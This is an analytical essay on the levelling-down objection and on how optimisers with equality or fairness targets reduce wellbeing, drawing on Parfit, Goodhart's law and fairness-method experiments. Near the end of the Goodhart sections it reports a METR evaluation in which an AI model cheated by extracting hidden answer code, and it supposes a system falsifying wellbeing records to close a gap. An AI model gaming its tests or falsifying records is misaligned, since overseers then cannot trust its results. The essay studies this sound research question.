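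The dispute about "one respect" matters for a machine even when its overall verdicts are right. Parfit (2012) rejects the suggestion that we should judge moral theories only by their verdicts all things considered. A theory can give the right verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse. The same kind of mistake in software has practical consequences, because a term that rewards levelling down may have no effect while other terms outweigh it, and then determine the outcome when someone raises its weight or when the wellbeing data omit a loss.

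So a good deal depends on the weights, and pluralists have no principled way to choose them. Parfit compares everyone at 150 with half the people at *N* and half at 200, and asks how high *N* must be before the unequal outcome is better. For values between about 120 and 150 he thinks we may find this hard to answer. A person can leave it unanswered, but a program cannot. If the objective is the average minus *w* times the gap between the two halves, the two outcomes tie when

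$$\frac{N+200}{2}-w(200-N)=150$$

The tie comes at about 133 with *w* = 0.25 and at 150 with *w* = 0.5. With *w* = 0.6, the objective ranks an outcome with everyone at 150 above one with half at 151 and half at 200, even though everyone is better off in the second.

Parfit calls people who would accept that ranking strong egalitarians. Moderate egalitarians believe that inequality is bad but never bad enough to make an outcome worse overall when it is worse for nobody. Their welfare function is therefore monotone. Parfit shows that moderates can still let equality outweigh a larger total benefit, although critics sometimes dismiss their view as trivial because they think it rules this out. Moderates prefer half at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but they may prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the better-off would gain more than three times what the worse-off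 would lose. Under the formula above, any *w* between about 0.27 and 0.5 gives both judgements.

He argues that the moderate position works because the two values "roughly march in step". If inequality grows and nobody loses, somebody must have gained, and a large increase in inequality requires large gains. In a note he mentions a possible exception, suggested by Shelly Kagan, in which very few people rise far above everyone else. The total gain is then small compared with the size of the population, but on some measures the loss of equality is large.

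The political philosopher Shlomi Segall also defends telic equality. He holds that undeserved inequalities are bad in themselves, and not just because of concern for the poor or the worst-off. If he is right, the objective needs a separate term for equality and cannot rely on priority or a minimum level. It also needs information about which inequalities people deserve, which a list of wellbeing scores doesn't contain. Neither point determines how much weight equality should get, and even if step 1 is defended, an optimiser that gives equality too much weight would still choose Levelled.

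### How much weight inequality can carry

Kagan's exception becomes a serious problem if we measure inequality by adding up everyone's complaints. Temkin favours such a measure. He reasons that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another through no fault of their own, it should be even worse for two people to be in that position. The badness of inequality is then the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, leaving out gaps that are the worse-off person's own fault.

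Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, tests this measure on a population of *n* people who are all at 1 except for one person at 2. That person is one point ahead of *n* − 1 others, so the inequality comes to *n* − 1. Bringing the person down to 1 removes all of it and costs one point of wellbeing. For the levelling down to count as worse overall, each point of inequality must have a weight *w* such that

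$$w(n-1)<1$$

As *n* grows, the highest safe weight shrinks towards zero. Capping how much total inequality can count doesn't solve the problem, because the cap would also have to be almost zero. Gustafsson concludes that, on the additive measure, the importance of inequality relative to wellbeing must be zero or arbitrarily close to it.

For three people the highest safe weight is just under 0.5. Here are the five options scored by total wellbeing minus *w* times the sum of the gaps:

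| Option | Total | Sum of gaps | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 20 | 16 | 13.6 | 4 | −44 |
| Transfer | 18 | 4 | 16.4 | 14 | 2 |
| Growth | 36 | 32 | 23.2 | 4 | −92 |
| Levelled | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ruin | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The optimiser picks Growth at a weight of 0.4 and Levelled at a weight of 4. The middle column, with a weight of 1, is more worrying. The optimiser picks Transfer there, which might please a designer who saw only that result. But if Transfer became unavailable, the same objective would pick Levelled over both Growth and the Status quo. Ruin never comes first, so even a badly weighted pluralist objective breaks the tie that a pure inequality measure leaves.

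Gustafsson's argument is strongest against a single weight for populations of every size. At any given size, a weight low enough to avoid rewarding levelling down can still let inequality outweigh a higher average, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. If *w* is set at 1/*n* in the Divided World, just inside the limit, the gaps reduce the score by 25 points per person, from 150 to 125, and a world with everyone at 140 scores higher.

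Reusing the same weight for a larger population is dangerous. Suppose a team tests its software on 100 people with a weight of 0.005, about half the highest safe value for a group that size. If it then runs the software on a million people with the same weight, one more point for the best-off person lowers the score by almost 5,000.

Gustafsson notes that the Gini coefficient and measures based on the average gap avoid the problem. Dividing by the size of the population has its own effects when that size can change. It also gives up Temkin's reason for adding complaints, since a second person's complaint no longer simply adds to the first.

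### Equality as a common good

Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen deny that a principle of equality must favour levelling down in any respect. On what they call the common good conception, the ideal is for everyone to have the highest average welfare that any available distribution achieves. We judge an actual distribution by how far it is from this ideal. Levelling down does not count as progress towards equality, because the ideal is equality at a high level.

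In the three-person example, Growth has the highest average, so the ideal is 12 for each person. Everyone is ten points below that ideal in Levelled and eleven points below it in Ruin, which breaks the tie between them in favour of Levelled.

The difficult part is measuring the distance. Suppose the only available outcomes are (30, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 3). The first averages 12, so the ideal is again 12 each. If we add up the differences from 12, the first outcome is 36 points away and the second only 27, because the first person's 30 counts as 18 points of error. An optimiser that minimised this distance would take 27 points from that person without benefiting anyone. Christiano and Braynen's rule for comparing distributions is supposed to make any Pareto improvement less unjust, so they have to exclude distances of this kind.

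One way to do that is to count only shortfalls. If we square each person's shortfall from 12 and add them up, Growth scores 64, Transfer 110, the Status quo 120, Levelled 300 and Ruin 363, where lower is better. This objective passes the best-off test, and if illness keeps C at 2, it gives no reason to hurt A and B. But it measures each person against a fixed level instead of against other people, so it looks a lot like the priority view with a ceiling.

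It also requires the software to calculate correctly the best average it could reach. If a planning program left out Growth, it would set the ideal at about 6.7, and A's and B's points above that level would not count.

### Inequality as the result of wrongdoing

A deontic egalitarian can avoid the objection by rejecting step 1. If inequality does not in itself make outcomes worse, it does not follow that closing a gap makes an outcome better in any respect. Parfit suggests that such a person might believe we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the worse-off. Alternatively, they might believe that the worse-off have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down.

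But in the Divided World, a deontic egalitarian cannot call the unequal world worse, because nobody has done anything wrong. Parfit also imagines that we are about to hand out equal shares of something when a gust of wind scatters it unequally. If our only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to redistribute, because the wind's distribution involved no favouritism. People who think that natural bad luck calls for a remedy will want a further reason for equality.

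Part of the view can be written as a constraint that allows closing a gap only if the worse-off gain. That rules out Levelled and Ruin. But it would allow a move from the Status quo to (3, 3, 3), where C gains one point and A and B lose twelve between them. The constraint therefore prevents pure levelling down but permits almost any amount of waste as long as the worse-off gain a little.

In an appendix on John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off group, Parfit distinguishes the claim that inequality is unjust *unless it benefits* the worst-off from the claim that it is unjust *only if it harms* them. If the Status quo, Levelled and Ruin are the only options, C can never have more than 2, so the inequality in the Status quo neither benefits nor harms C. An optimiser that had to avoid injustice would reject the Status quo and choose Levelled under the first wording,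 but could keep the Status quo under the second. Parfit finds support for both claims in Rawls's text and argues that Rawls really believed the second.

The larger difficulty is that a distribution does not show whether anyone did wrong. The Status quo is (10, 8, 2) whether C fell ill or A and B robbed C. To distinguish these cases, an objective would have to score histories, including who did what and which alternatives they had. Similarly, Jackson had no city pools after the closures, just like a town that never built any. Justice White objected to how Jackson came to have none, and a score computed only from access to pools could not reflect that.

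## Why stronger optimisation makes the fault worse

A weak optimiser with an equality target can do some good. Suppose a tax office must minimise the largest gap between A, B and C, and can choose only between Status quo and Transfer. It picks Transfer, and C rises from 2 to 5. A more capable system with the same target can also bring about Growth, Levelled and Ruin. It closes the gap completely, and C falls back to 2 or down to 1.

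Since the old options are still there, extra options can't lower the best score an optimiser can reach, but they can easily lower whatever the score leaves out.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. The simpler, better-known form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which this happens. It considers a regulator who cannot act on the true goal directly, and so accepts only states of the world that score above some threshold on a proxy. The higher the threshold, the harder the regulator is optimising.

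The regressional variant comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. Suppose a government tries 100 anti-poverty schemes, runs a small survey after each one, and adopts the scheme with the smallest measured income gap. The winner's survey probably understated the gap by chance. If survey errors vary about as much as the real effects do, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of the winner's measured lead over the average scheme is real. The government gets less equality than it expected but still does better than if it had picked at random.

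The extremal variant is more dangerous. Here optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A designer who has seen only the Status quo and Transfer will notice that C gained three points when the gap fell from 8 to 2. A straight line through those two cases predicts that C will have 6 when the gap reaches zero, but in Levelled, where the gap is zero, C has 2. The relationship can also change at a boundary, such as the point beyond which C's illness rules out any further improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal one to extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures often come with little or no warning.

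The causal variant arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose the difference in waiting times between two hospitals used to shrink when the slower one hired more nurses, which also helped patients. A manager who has to close the gap can instead make patients wait longer at the faster hospital. The gap then shrinks without any improvement in staffing, so a smaller gap no longer indicates better care. The manager could also edit the recorded times, like the teacher in Manheim and Garrabrant's example who changes pupils' grades.

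The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Similarly, if a ministry pays schools a bonus for narrowing the gap between their strongest and weakest pupils, a school can earn it by teaching the strongest pupils less.

The variants often occur together, but noise alone would never lead anyone to choose Levelled. That choice requires either a relationship that fails at the extreme or an intervention that bypasses whatever used to make equality a good sign.

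### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about *L* attributes of the world but can include only *J* of them in the objective. This proxy objective rises with each included attribute and does not depend on the rest, whereas true utility *U* rises with all *L*. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so each state *s* must satisfy *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

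Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. With starting values of 2, 2, 6 and 6 and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the optimisation could go like this:

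| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked only at the midpoint would conclude the system was working well.

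In the table the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and community wellbeing cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) This is true, roughly, when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses as it increases. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, neither a different algorithm nor a different choice of *J* attributes prevents the loss.

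### Equality as the named attribute

We can apply the model to equality by using a proxy that includes equality but omits the level of wellbeing. The first theorem then requires a trade-off between the two, so that the optimiser can always gain a little more equality by reducing wellbeing a little.

Equality and average wellbeing sometimes compete. Suppose people respond slightly differently to the same treatment, so that the largest gap between them is never less than 1 per cent of their average level. The smallest possible gap is then 0.12 when the average is 12, and 0.01 when the average is 1. An optimiser that minimises the largest gap will therefore give up 11 points of average wellbeing to remove 0.11 points of inequality, and will keep lowering the average until it reaches the minimum. If perfect equality is possible, the optimiser has no reason to lower wellbeing further once the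 gap reaches zero. The model therefore explains well why an optimiser would move towards Levelled. It explains a move towards Ruin only where some inequality always remains and the measure of inequality shrinks along with everyone's level. The Gini coefficient does not shrink in this way.

The model fits less well if its attributes are the wellbeing levels of A, B and C. Every proxy in the model rises when an attribute it includes rises, but an equality score falls when A alone gains. In the recommender example, diversity declines because the system spends its resources elsewhere, whereas an optimiser that minimises the gap improves its score by making A worse off.

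That difference weakens one of the paper's remedies, in which a person keeps updating the proxy. If the system can waste resources freely, the person can guarantee no better result than they would get by switching it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient system, one that never changes the world more than it has to for a given score. They show that a person can then secure steady gains by repeatedly naming the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided the system moves slowly enough. But levelling down can be efficient in this sense. If C cannot be raised above 2, taking eight points from A and six from B is the smallest change that brings the gap to zero.

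Their other remedy is to hold the unnamed attributes constant, and it works better here. If total wellbeing has to stay at 20, as in the Status quo, the optimiser can narrow the gap only by moving points between people. It could choose (7, 8, 5) but not Levelled. It could not choose Growth either, and ruling out any gain in total wellbeing is a serious drawback. In a real system, someone would also have to list everything that must stay constant, which is close to the designer's original problem.

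Naming every attribute doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. They prove that some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth *η* or less exactly when some Pareto efficient outcome is worth that little. They add that the result doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

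A lot then depends on which attributes are listed. If they are the wellbeing of A, B and C, the frontier contains only Growth and Transfer. Maximising a proxy that rises with each person's wellbeing may leave C badly off, but it will never lead to Levelled. If the attributes are equality and total wellbeing, Levelled is on the frontier too, because no other option has both a gap of zero and a total as high as 6. Maximising some proxy that rises with both will therefore lead to Levelled, as the pluralist score with a weight of 4 on inequality did.

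### A bad proxy or a bad goal

Two different mistakes can produce Levelled. In the first, the designer wants fairness but uses equality as a proxy for it, and the optimiser finds an outcome that is equal but unfair. This is an ordinary proxy failure of the kind Goodhart's law describes. Hughes and colleagues wanted their software agents to cooperate, so inequity aversion failed as a proxy when an envious agent destroyed its neighbour's apples for no gain.

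In the second case, the designer wants only equality, like Parfit's pure egalitarian. Goodhart's law doesn't apply, because the measure and the goal are the same. The optimiser does what the designer asked, so the mistake is in the designer's goal.

A bad proxy and a bad goal can both produce (2, 2, 2), but they need different repairs. Someone with a bad proxy can look for a better measure, add terms for what is missing, or stop optimising while the proxy still tracks the goal. A more capable system might also work out what the designer meant. None of these repairs fixes a bad goal. More accurate measurement would make the levelling down more exact, and a weaker optimiser would only do less of it. A system that understood the designer perfectly would still choose an equal outcome, and would have no reason to prefer a good equal outcome to a bad one.

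Designers may not know which mistake they are making. One way to find out is to show them Levelled before anyone runs the system. A designer who objects wants something besides equality, and the objective should include it. I suspect most people who say they want equality would object, so the bad proxy is probably the more common mistake, but plenty of objectives are written as if equality were the only goal.

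### Fairness measures as targets

Group fairness methods in machine learning use equality between groups as a proxy for fairness. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue that anyone who optimises accuracy under a fairness constraint is betting on an exception to Goodhart's law. They think this is a poor bet because fairness measures are "particularly sensitive" to the law.

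Their reason is that an equal statistic indicates fairness only under certain moral and factual assumptions, and the optimiser has no access to those assumptions. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. If a biased appraisal system has lowered everyone's scores in one group by about the same amount, a lower threshold for that group corrects the bias directly. But if a disease is equally common in two groups and often shows no symptoms in one of them, parity requires more diagnoses in that group, although nothing in the data indicates who the extra patients should be. If the treatment has severe side effects, some healthy people will suffer them so that the diagnosis rates are equal.

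Another measure, equalised odds, requires each group to have the same recall and the same rate of false alarms. Weerts and colleagues examine a 2016 method by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro that meets this requirement by adjusting the score at which the system flags someone. It can set a different threshold for each group and choose between two thresholds at random. But changing the threshold doesn't make a model better at telling sick people from healthy ones. When the model is worse at this for one group, the method can equalise the error rates only by adding randomness to the decisions for the other group.

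Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of the sick people in group A and 60 per cent in group B, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy people in each. A crude way to equalise the two groups is to ignore the model for three-eighths of group A and flag a random tenth of those people. The false-alarm rate in group A stays at 10 per cent, but the share of sick people found there falls to 60 per cent. Out of every 100 sick people in group A, 30 more go undetected, and nobody in group B is better off.

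Weerts and colleagues recognise this as levelling down, but point out that the same method can have a different effect when places are limited. If an employer can interview only twenty people, wrongly rejecting someone from group A opens a place for someone from group B, so somebody gains, though whether that is fair is debatable.

The examples are deliberately simple and cover only direct, short-term effects. They also don't compare fairness measures with other kinds, so the word "particularly" rests on an argument about how much a fairness measure leaves out. That argument is a good one, because error rates can stay equal under any amount of optimisation while the reason for wanting them equal disappears.

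### When over-optimising does no harm

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and many proxies still work under heavy optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. The loss is strictly limited if the proxy and the true goal share a scale and never differ by more than *ε* on any option. The optimiser's choice is then at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most *ε* and underrate the best option by at most *ε*.

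Without such a limit, the size and pattern of the errors determine whether stronger optimisation does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same shift from useless to harmful as the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

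*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, Goodhart's law takes a benign form: the correlation between proxy and goal approaches zero among the highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. If the error is independent and the goal has twice its variance, each extra point on the proxy brings a gain of about two-thirds of a point in the goal.

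They also construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. Very large errors are fairly common in this case, so an extremely high score nearly always comes from an error, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. The link between errors and the goal matters a great deal because, according to their summary, the same combination of tails produces only the weak form when the two are independent.

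Unlike the scores in these models, an equality score has a maximum, which it reaches when the gap between people is zero. The result of maximising equality therefore depends on what the outcomes at that maximum are like. Suppose each of three people can have any whole number of points from 0 to 10, which gives 1,331 possible outcomes, 11 of them perfectly equal. A random choice among all 1,331 gives an average wellbeing of 5, and the worst-off person averages about 2.3. A random choice among the 11 equal outcomes gives the same average wellbeing, but the worst-off person's average rises to 5. So if ties are broken at random, equality is useless as a proxy for total wellbeing but quite helpful as a proxy for the position of the worst-off, who still average only 5 of a possible 10 points.

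An optimiser rarely chooses between tied outcomes at random, however. If every point of wellbeing takes resources to maintain and the optimiser picks the equal outcome that uses the fewest, everyone ends up at 0, which is the strong form of the law. If it has to hand out exactly 15 points, the only equal outcome is (5, 5, 5), and no other division of that total would leave the worst-off better off. Equality is therefore a mild case when something outside the objective, such as a fixed stock or a guaranteed minimum, rules out the bad outcomes that get the top score. It is a severe case when the optimiser can easily destroy wellbeing, because the proxy's largest errors then occur among the outcomes it scores highest.

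Which case applies depends partly on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable optimiser of a fixed, outcome-based proxy does worse than a system that knows nothing. In its example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout, so the danger comes from competence. The paper also proves that, under these conditions, the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as the tax office did some good when it could reach only Transfer. The conditions are demanding, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most of the score-exploiting behaviour in earlier research was harmless.

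Current systems do exploit scores when they can. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but regards neither figure as robust. The tasks did not involve equality, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But a system that behaved this way with an equality target, and had access to the wellbeing records, could reach a gap of zero by changing the records, which would be easier than helping C or hurting A and B.

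## Measured cases in classifiers and advertising

An optimiser can close a gap between groups without falsifying any records. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies the common fairness measures, and a method that makes a classifier worse for everybody moves it in that direction. Since 2022, several research teams have checked whether fairness methods do this. Another team bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to find out who gained and lost from a fairness system that Meta built under a legal settlement.

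### Measures that a constant answer satisfies

For each person, let *Y* be 1 if the person really has the condition the classifier looks for, let *Ŷ* be 1 if the classifier flags them, and let *G* be their group. Demographic parity, the rule that each group gets the same share of positive decisions, then becomes:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal recall, so it considers only the people who have the condition:

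$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b)$$

A classifier that flags everyone satisfies both requirements exactly, because all four probabilities are 1. A classifier that flags nobody also satisfies them, because all four are 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. Mittelstadt and colleagues call such measures underspecified, since a system can pass by giving positive decisions to nobody or to everybody. The model that tells every patient they are healthy therefore has perfect parity as well as high accuracy.

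Levelled and Ruin tied for the same reason. Developers usually break the tie by choosing the most accurate classifier that satisfies the measure. This rules out the coin toss, but it also determines who is made worse off when the gap closes. With a rare disease, that may be the patients whom the classifier used to find.

### How accuracy determines who loses

Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to explain the problem, and trace it to the decisions about which the classifier is least confident. Suppose a classifier estimates each patient's risk of cancer, its estimates are right on average, and it knows more about Group A than about Group B:

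| Group | Estimated risk | People | People with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| A | below 1% | 980 | 5 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| B | below 1% | 940 | 6 |

The classifier flags everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent, to get as many decisions right as possible. In Group A it flags 20 people and finds 15 of the 20 cancers. In Group B it flags 10 people and finds 9 of the 20 cancers. The flag rate is therefore 2 per cent in Group A and 1 per cent in Group B, and recall is 75 per cent in Group A and 45 per cent in Group B.

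Closing either gap means changing some decisions, and the optimiser makes the changes that reduce accuracy least. If a person's risk is *p*, withdrawing their flag loses 2*p* − 1 correct decisions on average, and adding a flag loses 1 − 2*p*. Both losses are small when *p* is close to one-half, so the uncertain decisions change first. For example, withdrawing a flag from someone at 60 per cent risk loses an average of 0.2 correct decisions, and adding one for someone at 10 per cent loses 0.8.

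So the optimiser removes the flags from the ten people in Group A at 60 per cent. Four of them are healthy, and the classifier is now right about them. The other six have cancer, which the classifier now misses, and nobody in Group B gains a diagnosis. Both groups end up with a flag rate of 1 per cent and recall of 45 per cent, so the same change satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. Accuracy falls only from 98.9 to 98.8 per cent.

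Helping Group B would reduce accuracy far more. Flagging ten of the people with a 10 per cent risk would equalise the flag rates and find about one more cancer, but it would result in eight fewer correct decisions overall. Flagging all fifty would find five more cancers but result in forty fewer correct decisions, and recall in Group B would still be only 70 per cent.

The levelling down arises partly because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that considered a missed cancer twenty times worse would flag everyone with a 10 per cent risk, even without a fairness requirement. The result also depends on how many people are just below the threshold for flagging. If ten people in Group B had a risk of 45 per cent, flagging them would add only 0.1 expected errors each, and an optimiser that had to equalise the flag rates would raise Group B's rate instead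 of lowering Group A's. When a disease is rare and the classifier has little information about one group, few people in that group have estimated risks that close to the threshold.

### Two runs with fairness toolkits

Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried two open-source toolkits, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they used Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their classifier was a decision tree, which sorts people through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and they raised the chain's maximum length from four questions to ten.

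In both runs the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. That is closer to Transfer than to Levelled, and Mittelstadt and colleagues leave open whether it deserves the name of levelling down. High incomes are much more common than cancer, so both groups probably contain more people near the line, and adding positive decisions for the worse-off group is then cheap. (There is also some doubt about the data in the IBM run. The text says German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, while the caption of the chart says Adult.)

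The cancer example shows that an accuracy-maximiser can level down under a parity constraint, and the toolkit runs show that it doesn't always do so. Larger experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in practice.

### Fairness methods on face photographs

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that later studies repeat or qualify. They trained neural networks to recognise features such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They divided the people in the photographs into two groups, those the dataset labels male and everyone else. They then applied existing fairness methods and compared each resulting classifier with an ordinary one. Some methods added a penalty for unequal error rates, some showed the network more examples from under-represented groups, and one balanced the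 dataset with synthetic photographs.

On average over 13 features, every existing method tested made the classifier less accurate for the worse-served group. The gap narrowed because the better-served group lost even more accuracy. All but one method also reduced recall, even though the equal-opportunity gap is a difference in recall. This corresponds to Ruin in the three-person example, because the people the method was supposed to help also lost.

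Earlier papers had often missed this because they reported only overall accuracy and the size of the gap. Neither measure shows whether the disadvantaged group gained anything, but when both fell, readers assumed that accuracy had been lost to help that group.

### Why near-zero training error leads there

Zietlow and colleagues explain the result by dividing a group's error into three parts. The first, *N*, is noise: even the best classifier makes mistakes if people disagree about the right label. The second, *M*, is misfit, the error that remains because the classifier is too simple for the task. The third, *V*, is the additional error on new photographs that comes from having learned from one limited set. For groups 1 and 2, the expected gap on new photographs is then

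$$\left|(N_1+M_1+V_1)-(N_2+M_2+V_2)\right|$$

With a simple classifier and messy data, *N* and *M* are large and *V* is small. *N* and *M* also show up as errors on the training data, so a fairness method can detect those errors and move some of them from one group to the other. Balancing the errors in training has a good chance of balancing them on new cases too.

A large neural network can fit almost every training photograph, which makes *M* close to zero. CelebA also gives each photograph a single label, so the data contain no recorded disagreement and *N* counts as zero as well. That leaves

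$$\left|V_1-V_2\right|$$

which the training photographs can't reveal. The network gets nearly all of them right for both groups, so it already satisfies equal opportunity in training and the method has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on photographs that the network has not seen.

Yet the methods did narrow the gap on new photographs. Zietlow and colleagues suggest they did this by making the classifier worse in general, for example through noisier training or unsuitable synthetic images. This brings the classifier closer to random guessing, which is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose a network is right about 95 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other. If it starts guessing at random on a fifth of the photographs, its accuracy drops to 86 and 78 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The guessing narrows the gap without using any information about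 which group is worse off or why.

The argument applies only to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies. Demographic parity isn't one of them when the groups really differ, so a method may be able to enforce it using the training data alone. The explanation of how each method caused harm is also partly conjecture, because Zietlow and colleagues could not formally analyse so many different methods.

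### A better classifier with a wider gap

If the problem is poor performance on new photographs, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending similar photographs that share a label, using a network that produces realistic images. In the adaptive version, the software keeps checking a separate set of photographs to see which group it serves worst, and generates more examples for that group. Here are their results in percentages, averaged over 32 features:

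| Setting | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ordinary training | 89.41 | 85.68 | 23.18 |
| Two groups, adaptive method | 89.57 | 85.93 | 25.00 |
| Four groups, ordinary training | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| Four groups, adaptive method | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

With two groups and 10,000 training photographs, the adaptive method had higher overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy than the ordinary classifier, but its equal-opportunity gap was almost two points wider. Anyone who chose the classifier with the smaller gap would have kept the ordinary one, which was slightly less accurate for the worst-served group.

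But the gain is only a quarter of a percentage point, and the wider gap may reflect a real loss. In the experiment with 13 features, the blending method improved accuracy but reduced recall. A classifier can do that by raising fewer false alarms while missing more of the cases it should find. This hardly matters for detecting eyeglasses, but a patient being tested for cancer might well prefer the classifier with lower accuracy and higher recall.

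The four-group experiment used about 160,000 photographs and divided people by sex and by whether they had the feature in question. The worst-served group gained more than six points, the gap (still measured between men and women) nearly halved, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Fairness researchers had originally expected this trade-off, in which overall accuracy falls but the worst-off group gains substantially.

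Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its error on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. They warn against using the worst group's recall alone, because a classifier that flags everyone scores perfectly on it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which likewise set a minimum standard for how well the system serves each group.

### Later tests on images and tables

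Fairness methods look less harmful in some later studies, though not much more useful. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, including CelebA and two collections of skin images. They first tuned an ordinary classifier carefully, because any method looks good when compared with an untuned one. They then chose, from many trained versions, the one closest to a hypothetical ideal in which each group gets the highest accuracy that any version achieved for it.

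They then asked whether a fairness method could narrow the accuracy gap without doing worse than this classifier for any group. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat it. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, often improved both fairness and accuracy. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' diagnosis, since augmentation helps a network with photographs it has not seen. The finding on specialised methods is milder than the one from 2022, because a method can fail to beat a well-tuned classifier without harming everyone.

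Tan and colleagues had to guard their own procedure against levelling down. When every version of a method did worse than the ordinary classifier for both groups, they chose the version closest to that classifier, because choosing the version with the smallest gap between groups could have favoured random guessing. They also tested models that process both images and text, such as Llama and Qwen models released up to 2025, and found that these were more accurate on average but still performed worse for some groups. Making a model larger usually reduced the gap less than changing its architecture or training did.

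The results differ for tables of facts about people, such as income and age. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Software Fairness Dilemma*, 2025) applied eight fairness methods to 44 tasks built from five datasets, including Adult, German Credit and a set of criminal records. Depending on the method, the share of positive decisions for disadvantaged groups rose by a large margin in 37.5 to 84.4 per cent of the tasks, and the share for privileged groups fell by a large margin in 31.3 to 62.5 per cent. Larger improvements in fairness went with larger changes in both directions.

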